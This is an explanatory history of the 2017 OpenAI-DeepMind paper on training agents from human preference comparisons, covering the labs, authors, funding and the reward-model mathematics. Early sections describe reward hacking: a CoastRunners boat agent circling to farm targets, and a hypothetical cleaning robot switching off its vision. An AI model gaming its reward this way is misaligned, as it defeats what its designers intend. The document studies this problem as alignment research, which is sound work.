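# The 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind collaboration on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

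## What was the problem, and who were the two labs?

In June 2017 six researchers at two competing artificial intelligence laboratories published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on it at OpenAI in San Francisco, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind in London. They trained software agents to play video games and move simulated robots by showing people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which was better. This let the agents learn without a scoring rule written in advance.

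Christiano and colleagues presented the paper at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, then abbreviated NIPS), a leading machine-learning conference held that year in Long Beach, California, from 4 to 9 December. By then Brown had moved to Google Brain, another of Google's research groups. Christiano and colleagues list him there in the conference version, with a footnote saying he did the work while at OpenAI.

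### Reinforcement learning and the reward function

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. At each step the agent, which is the program being trained, receives an observation *o*, such as the picture on a game screen or the joint angles of a robot, and picks an action *a* using a rule called its policy. A reward function *r* assigns a number, *r*(*o*, *a*), to that observation and action. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible. The total is usually *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number just below 1, so later rewards count slightly less. In deep RL the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its internal settings, batch by batch, to make the actions that brought more reward more likely.

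The designer's goal enters through the reward function. If the function and the goal come apart, training follows the function.

Christiano and colleagues observe that the recent successes of deep RL had come in domains with a well-specified reward function, such as the score in an Atari game or the result of a game of Go. Their examples of harder tasks are having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg. Any reward function for such a robot has to use the robot's sensors, so someone must turn "the table is clean" into a formula over camera images and joint positions. A programmer can write a simple formula that roughly fits, but an agent may then score well on it without doing what the programmer intended. Christiano and colleagues connect this difficulty to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend.

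Six months earlier, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Amodei had illustrated the problem with an agent that the lab trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

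During training, the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat knocked them over. It settled into turning in a large circle there, timed to hit the three targets just as they reappeared. While doing this, it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could reach by completing the course normally.

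The learning algorithm had worked, since it found a policy with a higher total reward than racing would have earned. The mistake was using the score as a stand-in for the race. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores highly on the reward it is given without doing what its designers wanted. DeepMind (2020) later described the points for targets as a shaping reward, a bonus for steps along the way, and explained that such a bonus can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". A potential-based bonus rewards the change in some measure of progress, so (leaving discounting aside) a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing overall, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave points on every lap.

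Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies: learning from human demonstrations, learning from human feedback, and training on many similar games so that the agent learns a common-sense idea of the goal of a race. They wrote that a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. They also worried that a neural network used as the reward function might assign high reward to situations that correspond to no real goal. That worry applies directly to the method Amodei and his co-authors published the following June.

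One boat in one game is limited evidence that reward functions are hard to write in general. OpenAI had used a score that the game's makers designed for players, and somebody who had watched the agent circle could have started rewarding it for distance along the course instead. A backflip is a fairer test because OpenAI's researchers wrote the reward function themselves. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray report that writing one for a simulated one-legged robot took two hours. Their formula multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a factor that grew with the robot's height, with the effort of its joints in the direction they were already moving, and with its backward travel. The robot learned to flip, but the flip was "a lot less elegant" than that of the robot trained on less than an hour of human judgments. In the paper itself, Christiano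 and colleagues say it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for behaviours of this kind, which is too strong for the backflip, since OpenAI published a working one. The comparison supports the more modest claim that, for some tasks, a person can recognise good behaviour faster than an expert can define it, and the result may look better.

There were already other ways to train an agent without writing a reward function by hand. A person can demonstrate the task, and the agent can either copy the demonstration or infer a reward function from it (inverse reinforcement learning). This fails when people cannot perform the behaviour, as with a robot that has many joints and an inhuman shape. A person can also watch the agent and reward it directly, but deep RL systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to score all of it would be prohibitively expensive.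 Christiano and colleagues estimated that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. They wanted a method that required people only to recognise good behaviour, that non-experts could use, that scaled to large problems and that took little of people's time. They trained a second neural network to predict the human choices and used its predictions as the reward.

### DeepMind and OpenAI at the start of 2017

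DeepMind was the older and richer of the two labs. Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* names Alphabet as the buyer, but Google didn't create Alphabet, which became its parent company and DeepMind's owner, until 2015. DeepMind was best known for its work on games. Its researchers had trained neural networks to play Atari games from the screen image, and in March 2016 their program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Games like these have the well-specified rewards that Christiano and colleagues had in mind.

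OpenAI launched as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015, eighteen months before the paper appeared. Its founders included Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; the engineer Greg Brockman; and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, whom the others had hired away from Google. Many of their emails became public through *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's later lawsuit over OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure, and through OpenAI's published replies to him. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the web forum LessWrong, puts both sets in order, and its compiler reports checking every message. A second copy, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, keeps bulleted lists that the first omits.

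Brockman told Musk in a January 2018 email that OpenAI had started 2017 with about 40 people. The size of its funding is less clear. In November 2015 Musk urged the others to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and he offered to cover whatever other donors did not. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his actual contributions in the first years at $38 million. OpenAI also got some of its computing power at a discount. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of cloud computing for $10 million over three years, on condition that it help promote Microsoft's products. Musk objected, but accepted revised terms after Microsoft dropped the condition.

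The archive has only an outsider's estimate of DeepMind's spending. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since gone to Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses had been around $250 million in 2016, excluding computing. He was arguing that OpenAI could not keep up with Google, so he had some reason to choose a high figure. By his estimate, DeepMind spent more than six times as much in that one year as Musk gave OpenAI over several years. Sutskever said in July 2017 that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics processors, the chips on which neural networks train, from Google Brain for AlphaGo alone.

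Altman and Musk saw OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind from the start. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that AI was probably unstoppable, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman passed on word that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and he proposed raising their pay. Brockman later confirmed that salaries went up by $100,000 the next day, and that he had asked the founding team to promise to ignore all counteroffers. In February 2016 Musk urged Brockman to raise offers further, since otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

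The fear persisted after the paper came out. In September 2017, during a dispute over who would control a for-profit OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk of his worry that Hassabis might use AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can do) to create a dictatorship, and said they shared it. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) likewise describes OpenAI's founders as offering an alternative to Google DeepMind because they feared that one technology giant would monopolise the most powerful systems.

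Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed in pre-trial testimony in September 2025 that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Nadella is not a neutral witness, because Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI. The same article quotes Musk's complaint that OpenAI was "not a serious counterweight to DeepMind/Google", but he wrote that around the end of 2018, after he had left the board, so it is weak evidence of the mood in early 2017.

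Brockman also had a second purpose, which fits a joint paper much better. In November 2015, while drafting the launch announcement, he told Musk that he hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely". In March 2016, he told a magazine's fact-checker that OpenAI thought it best, in the short term, to give its research away. With that policy, OpenAI had few secrets to protect in a project on Atari games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues thank both OpenAI and DeepMind for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration".

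The emails are one-sided evidence about DeepMind because their writers were competing with it for staff and had reason to portray it unfavourably to the man funding them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024) quotes Nando de Freitas, who reported directly to Hassabis at the time, calling most of their claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish". He added that DeepMind had opened its labs to Musk and others, and that they had abused that openness. The trial did not settle who was right about OpenAI's founding purpose either. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury found Musk had sued too late and rejected his claims without ruling on their merits.

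In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the preference paper, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) cited the company's part in founding the Partnership on AI, an industry body, as evidence that the company took its responsibilities seriously. Seven months later Brockman told Musk that Hassabis had created the Partnership "to steal OpenAI's thunder". So I think the rivalry was real, but it was mostly between founders, over money, talent and who would get to AGI first. Nothing in the emails suggests that they extended it to safety research.

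### The two safety teams before the paper

Both labs had a safety team by June 2017. Leike and colleagues mention "a team dedicated to technical AI Safety" at DeepMind. Amodei, Christiano and Ray call their project representative of the OpenAI safety team's work and invite readers to apply. Neither announcement gives its team's founding date, leader or size.

The paper's author list is a poor guide to who was on each lab's safety team. Legg was a founder of DeepMind whose duties went well beyond one team, Brown left OpenAI within months, and Ray signed OpenAI's announcement but is not listed on the paper. OpenAI had about 40 people at the start of 2017 and also had to staff projects in robotics and video games, so it can have spared only a small group for safety.

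OpenAI's founders included safety in their plans before the lab existed. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that safety "should be a first-class requirement", and that November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI could release a technology that might endanger humanity. We can't infer from these intentions about governance how many researchers would work on the technical problem.

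Amodei and Christiano co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 survey of open research questions, and the CoastRunners post followed that December. Leike had co-written a 2016 workshop paper with David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier on agents that are penalized for observing their rewards, a problem close to that of how to use scarce human feedback. These are works by people who joined the collaboration, not a full record of either team. A count of papers would also understate OpenAI's work. Brockman wrote of OpenAI in January 2018 that "we don't encourage paper writing".

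One email gives a hint of where the preference work ranked among OpenAI's priorities. On the evening of 12 June 2017, the day DeepMind announced the paper, Sutskever sent Musk the first of a planned series of fortnightly updates. He covered the lab's need for more computing power, its program for the video game Dota 2, the rapid learning of new games, a robotic hand, and training by self-play, in which agents improve by competing with one another. He did not mention the collaboration with DeepMind, unless he counted it among the "few more cool smaller projects" he promised to report once they had significant results. Musk was a donor who cared about beating DeepMind, so Sutskever may have left it out to be tactful.

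## How did researchers at competing labs come to work together?

Leike has given the clearest first-hand account of how the collaboration began. In 2023 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he, Christiano and Amodei had each concluded independently that training agents on human feedback was "the way to go", and then collaborated. He was recalling events from six years earlier and did not say who approached whom. The dated evidence supports his account, except that "independently" fits Leike better than the other two, because Christiano and Amodei had already published together in 2016 on a list of problems that included this one.

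### The safety agenda of June 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) examined how machine-learning systems can cause unintended harm, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. The robot's designers may give it the wrong objective. If it earns reward only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase to finish sooner (a negative side effect), and if it earns reward for finding no mess, it may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). Even with the right objective, the robot may do damage while it learns, by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or later, by taking its office habits to a factory floor.

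The preference paper addressed the remaining problem, scalable oversight, in which the designers can recognise the right behaviour but checking it takes too much effort to do often. For example, the robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything. Amodei and colleagues suggested studying this as RL in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its steps. One method they proposed was to train a model to predict the reward, and to use its predictions on the steps where the real reward was missing. A year later, Christiano, Amodei and their new co-authors did much the same thing with human comparisons.

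Nobody on the 2016 author list worked at DeepMind. Amodei and colleagues list Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI. Wired's 2017 article on the preference paper counted DeepMind among the contributors to the 2016 paper, but the notices published at the time do not support this. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) describes a paper led by Google Brain researchers, with co-authors from OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford. Olah (2016) lists the same four institutions in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*.

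The most likely cause of the mistake is the word "Google", since Google owned both DeepMind and Google Brain. DeepMind was also in the news that month for its own safety work. According to eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*, DeepMind had announced a partnership with Oxford researchers on a "kill switch" for AI systems barely two weeks earlier.

DeepMind staff did help informally. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues credit Greg Wayne of DeepMind with the idea of a "reward autoencoder", which would push an agent to act so that an onlooker could easily infer its goal. In their acknowledgements, they thank Legg and Laurent Orseau, also of DeepMind, for detailed feedback. So Wired was wrong about authorship, but there was a connection, since Legg had commented on the agenda a year before he published with two of its authors.

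The agenda also made a joint project easier to imagine. Olah wrote in his announcement that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been very hypothetical and speculative, and he and his co-authors chose problems they considered ready for experiments. Brian Christian, who interviewed many of these researchers for his book *The Alignment Problem*, told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, that the agenda had restated abstract worries as machine-learning problems that were "essentially shovel-ready". Two labs that disagreed about how to build advanced AI, or who should control it, could still agree on whether an agent had learned to play Pong from human judgments.

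### The authors' careers up to 2017

Amodei had trained in physics and biophysics and worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu before he joined Google Brain. His interest in alignment went back at least to 2014, when he took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, cites that discussion as a useful source on Amodei's early views. Amodei was still at Google Brain in June 2016, but he must have moved to OpenAI by December, when he was writing for it about the boat that went round in circles.

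Christiano had been thinking about human judgment as a training signal for some years before the collaboration. He was a graduate student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley who had posted on LessWrong since 2010, and the same essay dates his first significant alignment research to 2013 or earlier. In 2014 he published a proposal for "approval-directed agents", which have no long-term goals of their own. At each step, such an agent estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each available action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

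Like approval-direction, the 2017 method relies on predicting what a person would approve of. But its agents maximise predicted reward over many steps, so they can pursue the kind of long-term plans that approval-direction was meant to avoid. The earlier proposal explains why Christiano cared about predicting human judgments, but not by itself why he would test the idea on Atari games.

In his argument about "prosaic AGI", Christiano said that advanced AI might come from methods like the ones researchers already had, without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. According to *What just happened?*, he was answering people who thought useful safety work was impossible until someone knew more about what powerful AI would look like. If powerful systems may resemble current ones, experiments on current ones are worth doing. Christiano's affiliation changed from Berkeley to OpenAI between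 the papers of June 2016 and June 2017.

Leike came to experiments from even more abstract theory. He studied mathematics and computer science at Freiburg and worked on software verification during his master's degree. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he recalled becoming interested in the safety of AGI around 2012. He then did a PhD at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who invented a mathematical model called AIXI.

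AIXI is an idealised RL agent. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it. Leike showed that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, since its choices depend on which reference machine is used to define "simple". He also worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that specialised in alignment theory, on a version that could reason about other agents like itself. AIXI takes its reward signal as given, so the theory did not address where a good reward function comes from.

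After his PhD, Leike spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, because he wanted to concentrate on theory. There or soon after, he came to see experiments as the quicker way to learn something useful about safety. DeepMind's Atari results and AlphaGo had convinced him that deep RL was "going somewhere", he told the Future of Life Institute, but it had very little theory behind it. The existing theory suggested that learning with neural networks should not work reliably, and it failed in some simple counterexamples.

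Leike gave Wiblin and Harris (2018) a similar explanation for his move to DeepMind in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. Empirical safety work seemed neglected to him, and he thought DeepMind was a better place for it than FHI. DeepMind was still building up its very small safety team, so all three of the company's founders interviewed him, which he called atypical.

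A December 2016 workshop paper by Leike, Krueger, Evans and Salvatier falls between Leike's theoretical work and the 2017 experiments. In ordinary RL, an agent sees its reward after every action. In this paper, the agent chooses whether to look, and each look subtracts a fixed amount from its total reward. What it learns may improve all its later choices, so the agent has to estimate the information's long-term value. Calculating this exactly is intractable even when the agent only chooses between a few slot machines with unknown odds, so the researchers compared several rules of thumb.

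Christiano and colleagues cite the workshop paper in discussing when to ask a person for feedback. They write that their system would ideally choose the clips whose comparison had the highest expected value of information, but they used a cruder rule and left the better one to future work. Leike had thus reached the problem of scarce feedback through separate work, as he later said. He did have some connection to the OpenAI side through his co-author Krueger, whom Amodei and colleagues also thank for feedback on the 2016 agenda.

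Legg, like Leike, had written his PhD under Hutter. He finished it in 2008, and he had given talks about the dangers of AGI before he helped to found DeepMind. According to *What just happened?*, he also set up DeepMind's technical safety team. Leike joined that team to work on a danger that both men had taken seriously for years. Their shared background probably mattered to his recruitment, although he does not say so.

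Less is on record about Brown and Martic. Brown was a software engineer who had come to OpenAI from start-ups and lacked the research background of the other OpenAI authors. Martic was on DeepMind's safety team with Leike two years later.

### How the project ran

The six researchers probably did most of the work in the first half of 2017. Amodei joined OpenAI in the second half of 2016, and Leike was still publishing in December 2016 on agents that incur a penalty to observe their rewards. The NeurIPS deadline was in May 2017, and the paper came out on 12 June.

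Leike told 80,000 Hours that he had gone into the project thinking there was a "more than even chance" that they could not make the method work that well in the time they had. He was explaining why he had since become optimistic about alignment, and an unexpected success supports that explanation, so hindsight may have influenced the figure. But the paper does contain signs of a tight schedule. One of the authors judged the clips for two of the simulated robots, Reacher and Cheetah, "due to time constraints", while contractors judged them for the other robots.

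Christiano and colleagues did not publish a statement of who did what, but the order of their names suggests that OpenAI led the project and that Leike was the main contributor from DeepMind. Christiano is listed first, Leike second and Amodei last. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work and the last has supervised it, though researchers do not always follow this convention. This reading fits Leike's recollection in 2023 that the paper was joint work with Christiano and Amodei.

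Contractors made most of the human judgments in the standard tests, after reading one or two sentences about each task. The authors thank four of them by name: Tyler Adkisson, Mandy Beri, Jessica Richards and Heather Tran. For the new behaviours, such as the backflip, the authors judged the clips themselves. Nobody has recorded who wrote the code. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind employs research engineers to build what its researchers design, and Martic may have had that role.

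The two groups could work together without sharing their private code. They wrote their program in Google's TensorFlow and connected it to the games and robots through OpenAI Gym, both freely available. They trained the Atari agents with an algorithm that DeepMind researchers had published in 2016, and the robots with one by Schulman, the OpenAI co-author of the 2016 agenda. They ran the Atari experiments on virtual machines of a kind that anyone could rent from Google's cloud service.

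Brown remained an author after he moved to Google Brain, but because of the move, the preprint lists him with a personal email address and no employer. Each of his co-authors is listed with a lab, so the printed affiliations show only two of the three OpenAI authors.

The people who read drafts came from the same small circle. They included Orseau and Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind, Andrej Karpathy and Jack Clark at OpenAI, and Owain Evans, Leike's co-author from Oxford. People moved quickly within this circle. For example, Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed *Concrete Problems* as a milestone on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, and a year later she was at DeepMind.

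Leike described the paper as the start of a collaboration between the labs. When Wiblin asked whether it was one of several projects, Leike answered that the labs had "just started" working together on technical safety, that follow-up work was under way, and that he hoped they would work more closely in future. Wiblin and Harris published the interview in March 2018 but probably recorded it in 2017, since Leike refers to the paper as recent and to AlphaGo as the previous year's excitement.

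### Who paid for it

The experiments were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated the computing cost of one Atari run at about $25, for a day on a single-GPU machine that rented for about $700 a month. Five thousand human comparisons took about five hours, which they priced at $36 at the US minimum wage. At $25 each, a few hundred Atari runs would cost less than $10,000. Salaries for six researchers for even a few months would cost far more, and the labs paid those as their employers.

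In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, announced the largest outside grant in this account, $30 million to OpenAI over three years. The money was for general support, not a particular project. In return, the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected more benefit from the partnership, and the influence on safety and governance it brought, than from the funding alone.

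Open Philanthropy had close ties to two of the paper's authors. Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The advisory link predated the grant. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper it recommends, Karnofsky (2016) had already described four of that paper's six authors as friends and technical advisers. He also wrote that the paper's agenda was a good guide to the research his foundation would be most excited to fund. When an adviser recommends his own field to a friend, that is weak evidence that the field deserves the money, which is presumably why Open Philanthropy published the connections.

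Open Philanthropy announced its grant about two months before the conference deadline, when work on the preference paper must already have been under way, so the grant cannot have been the reason the work began. Christiano and colleagues mention no outside grant, and the only institutions they thank are OpenAI and DeepMind. Some of the money may have gone towards salaries in the final weeks, but nobody can trace general support to a single project.

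The Future of Life Institute has a clearer link to the paper's background. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that Christiano held one of its grants while he worked on the 2016 agenda. Musk had largely financed the grant programme, so his money supported Christiano both at Berkeley and, through OpenAI, during the preference work. The 2017 acknowledgements do not mention the institute.

Google funded everything DeepMind did, and there is no sign that DeepMind had a separate budget for the project. Leike told Wiblin that technical safety was so much shorter of people than of money that he "wouldn't really worry" about putting more money into the area.

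### Why the two labs agreed to it

Concern about safety is the motive with the most direct evidence. Christiano had written about learning from human approval since 2014, Amodei had included scalable oversight in a public research agenda, and Leike had changed fields and employers to work on such problems. Their paper's introduction presents the method as a step towards communicating people's real objectives to machines. *What just happened?* argues that the later engineering work on human feedback is hard to distinguish from what someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done. But it judges the whole line of research with hindsight and offers no evidence that the six researchers had another motive in 2017.

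The shortage of people that Leike described helps explain why the researchers looked outside their own labs. He said that DeepMind did not yet have many people working on safety, and that it also worked with FHI. OpenAI was still a small lab. A researcher at either lab who wanted a colleague with experience in both deep RL and alignment had few candidates, and some of the best worked for the competitor. This explanation is an inference from what Leike said about the field at the time, and no author has given it as the reason for the joint paper.

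Personal ties made the collaboration easier. Those within each half of the team are well documented. Amodei and Christiano had written the 2016 agenda together, and Leike and Legg had the same PhD supervisor. The known ties between the halves are weaker. Legg had commented on the agenda, and the two groups had acquaintances in common, such as Krueger. This shows that the groups knew each other's work by mid-2016, but not that they were friends.

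The project also seemed to threaten neither company's business, which must have helped, though no author or manager is on record as saying so. It used public tools and Atari games, cost little, and by Leike's estimate was more likely than not to disappoint. Human feedback later became commercially valuable in training ChatGPT, but neither lab had such a product to protect in 2017. A wish for good publicity about working together on safety may explain why both labs announced the paper, but it explains the research less well. Sutskever did not mention the project to Musk, which is evidence that OpenAI's leaders did not see it as a showpiece.

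The author list suggests that the project got past the rivalry between the labs' founders because each lab had someone involved who was senior enough to defend it internally. Legg was a founder of DeepMind, and Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team. If both wanted the project, Hassabis, Musk and Altman only had to not block it.

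## How does the method turn human comparisons into a goal?

The method trains the policy alongside a second neural network, the reward model, which gives each step of the agent's behaviour a number called the predicted reward. The reward model learns only from people's comparisons, and its predicted rewards are the policy's only training signal. In their conference abstract, Christiano and colleagues describe this as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour.

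Because the reward model and the agent are separate, a programmer can replace one and keep the other. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* announced RL-Teacher, a free version of the system with a reward model that works with any RL agent. Excluding the agents, the program has fewer than 1,000 lines of code.

### Three processes in parallel

As the agent plays, an RL algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward predicted by a reward model. Meanwhile, a second process shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or answers "can't tell". A third process trains the reward model to fit the answers collected so far, and the policy then trains on the revised rewards.

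The processes run in parallel because simulators run faster than people can answer. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. For the backflip, OpenAI reported that the simulated robot gained about 70 hours of experience while the person spent less than an hour answering. If the agent stopped for every answer, the computer would be idle for most of the run.

Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the system independently as a side project, had to handle cases where one process got ahead of another. According to his notes on the code, the agent discards new clips if earlier ones are still waiting, since it can always make more. The program never discards a human answer, so the question screen waits if the reward model is not ready to receive one.

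At the start of a run, the policy acts at random. In the worked example in the *rl-teacher* instructions, the program records clips of a robot arm moving randomly, then pauses until a person has judged 175 pairs. It trains the reward model on those judgments before it starts training the policy, and from then on it requests another comparison every few seconds.

### The formula

The program stores each comparison as the two clips and a pair of weights, μ₁ and μ₂. If the person prefers the first clip, the weights are 1 and 0. For a tie, they are ½ and ½. If the person cannot compare the clips, the program leaves the comparison out.

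To learn from these answers, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The reward model gives every step of a clip a predicted reward, written *r̂*(*o*, *a*). (For Atari, it uses the last four frames of the game and ignores the action.) Adding up the steps gives each clip a total, *R*₁ or *R*₂. Christiano and colleagues then assume that the probability of a person preferring the first clip is

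*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to work out scores from pairwise comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*R*₁) gives *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*R*₂ − *R*₁)), so only the difference between the totals matters. *P* is 50 percent when the totals are equal and about 95 percent when *R*₁ is 3 higher than *R*₂.

In the preprint, though not in the conference version, Christiano and colleagues compare the predicted rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A lead of 1 in total reward corresponds to about 174 points on the usual Elo scale. But unlike a chess federation, which rates players who have already played, the reward model has to rate clips that nobody has judged, using only what is in them.

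Training makes the formula's predictions match the answers by reducing a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For one pair this is

loss = −(μ₁ ln *P* + μ₂ ln(1 − *P*)),

and the program adds it up over the stored pairs. When the person has picked a clip, the loss is simply minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. It is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

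Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for the first clip and 1.0 for the second. The formula gives a 73.1 percent chance that the person prefers the first. Christiano and colleagues adjust this by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Half of the random answers favour each clip, so the chance becomes 0.9 × 73.1 + 5, or 70.8 percent. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.708, about 0.35, and training widens the gap between the two totals a little. If the person chooses the second, the loss is −ln 0.292, about 1.23, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about 2.4 times as large as when the person chooses the first. After a tie, the loss is 0.79, and training moves the totals closer together.

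The 10 percent allowance makes little difference in this example, but it matters much more when the gap is large. With a gap of 10, the plain formula puts the chance that a person picks the lower-scoring clip at about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistaken answer would add a loss of 10. But people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate, even on easy pairs. With the allowance, the predicted chance of either answer never falls below 5 percent, and the loss from a single answer never rises above 3.0.

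Rahtz wrote that he could not see how to include the allowance in a way that affected training, so he used the plain formula. Applying the allowance before taking the logarithm does affect training. When an answer contradicts a lead of 10, the plain formula pushes the rewards almost as hard as it can, while the adjusted one hardly moves them, in effect treating the answer as a mistake. But Rahtz trained agents to play Pong and to drive alongside other cars without the allowance, so it is not essential.

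A single comparison doesn't identify which moment of a clip was good, because the person judges all 25 steps of an Atari clip together. The reward model has to learn this from many pairs. If people usually prefer clips in which the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, the model can lower its loss by giving high reward to the frames where that happens.

Adding up the steps also assumes that people don't mind when the good and bad moments come in a clip. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and say that discounting would have been reasonable too. Their instructions to contractors address a related difficulty, how to weigh a good moment against a bad one. For the Reacher task, in which a robot arm should touch a red dot, they told contractors that being near the dot for a while and far from it for a while was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. Without such a rule, two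 careful people could give opposite answers about the same pair of clips.

### What the authors added

A neural network can memorise a few hundred answers without learning anything that applies to new clips. Christiano and colleagues therefore hold back a fraction 1/*e* of the answers, about 37 percent, and compare the loss on these with the loss on the answers used for training. They also add a penalty on the squares of the network's weights (ℓ₂ regularisation), which discourages it from fitting quirks in the data. The program adjusts this penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the ratio is higher, the network is probably memorising and needs a larger penalty. If it is lower, the penalty may be too large for the network to learn from the answers. For Atari, they also use dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training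 step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

The researchers also train three reward models instead of one. Each gets its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. A sample as large as the original set misses about 37 percent of it on average. The researchers hold back the same fraction, so the held-out answers for each model are presumably the ones its sample missed. The program averages the three models' predictions to get the reward for the policy. The predictions should agree where the answers give enough information about the reward, and are likely to differ elsewhere.

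Before averaging the models' outputs, the program normalises each one by shifting its rewards to an average of zero and rescaling them to a constant spread. This is necessary because the comparisons do not fix a zero point. Adding 5 to every step's reward would raise both clips' totals equally, since the clips are the same length, without changing any predicted preference. Christiano and colleagues chose a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, where the smaller figure let them keep the settings that already worked for the games' real scores.

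A mistake in normalisation can ruin a run. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) recalls that his agents failed to learn for a couple of months because his program normalised rewards and pixel data incorrectly, even though his reward model was predicting preferences accurately the whole time. So a reward model can agree with people about which clip is better and still produce rewards that an RL algorithm cannot learn from.

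The program also uses the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, gets each model's prediction for every pair, and sends the person those on which the predictions vary most. Suppose the models predict a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance that the person will prefer the left clip. At least two of them must be wrong, and the person's answer will help correct them. If all three predict 50 percent, the clips may be equally good, and the program is less likely to choose that pair. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues add that the candidates come from the agent's latest behaviour, where the policy needs accurate rewards.

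This rule's weakness is that the models' predictions may also differ on clips that are merely odd. Rahtz raised that possibility after his early experiments went better with randomly chosen pairs, and Christiano and colleagues admit that their rule made some tasks harder to learn.

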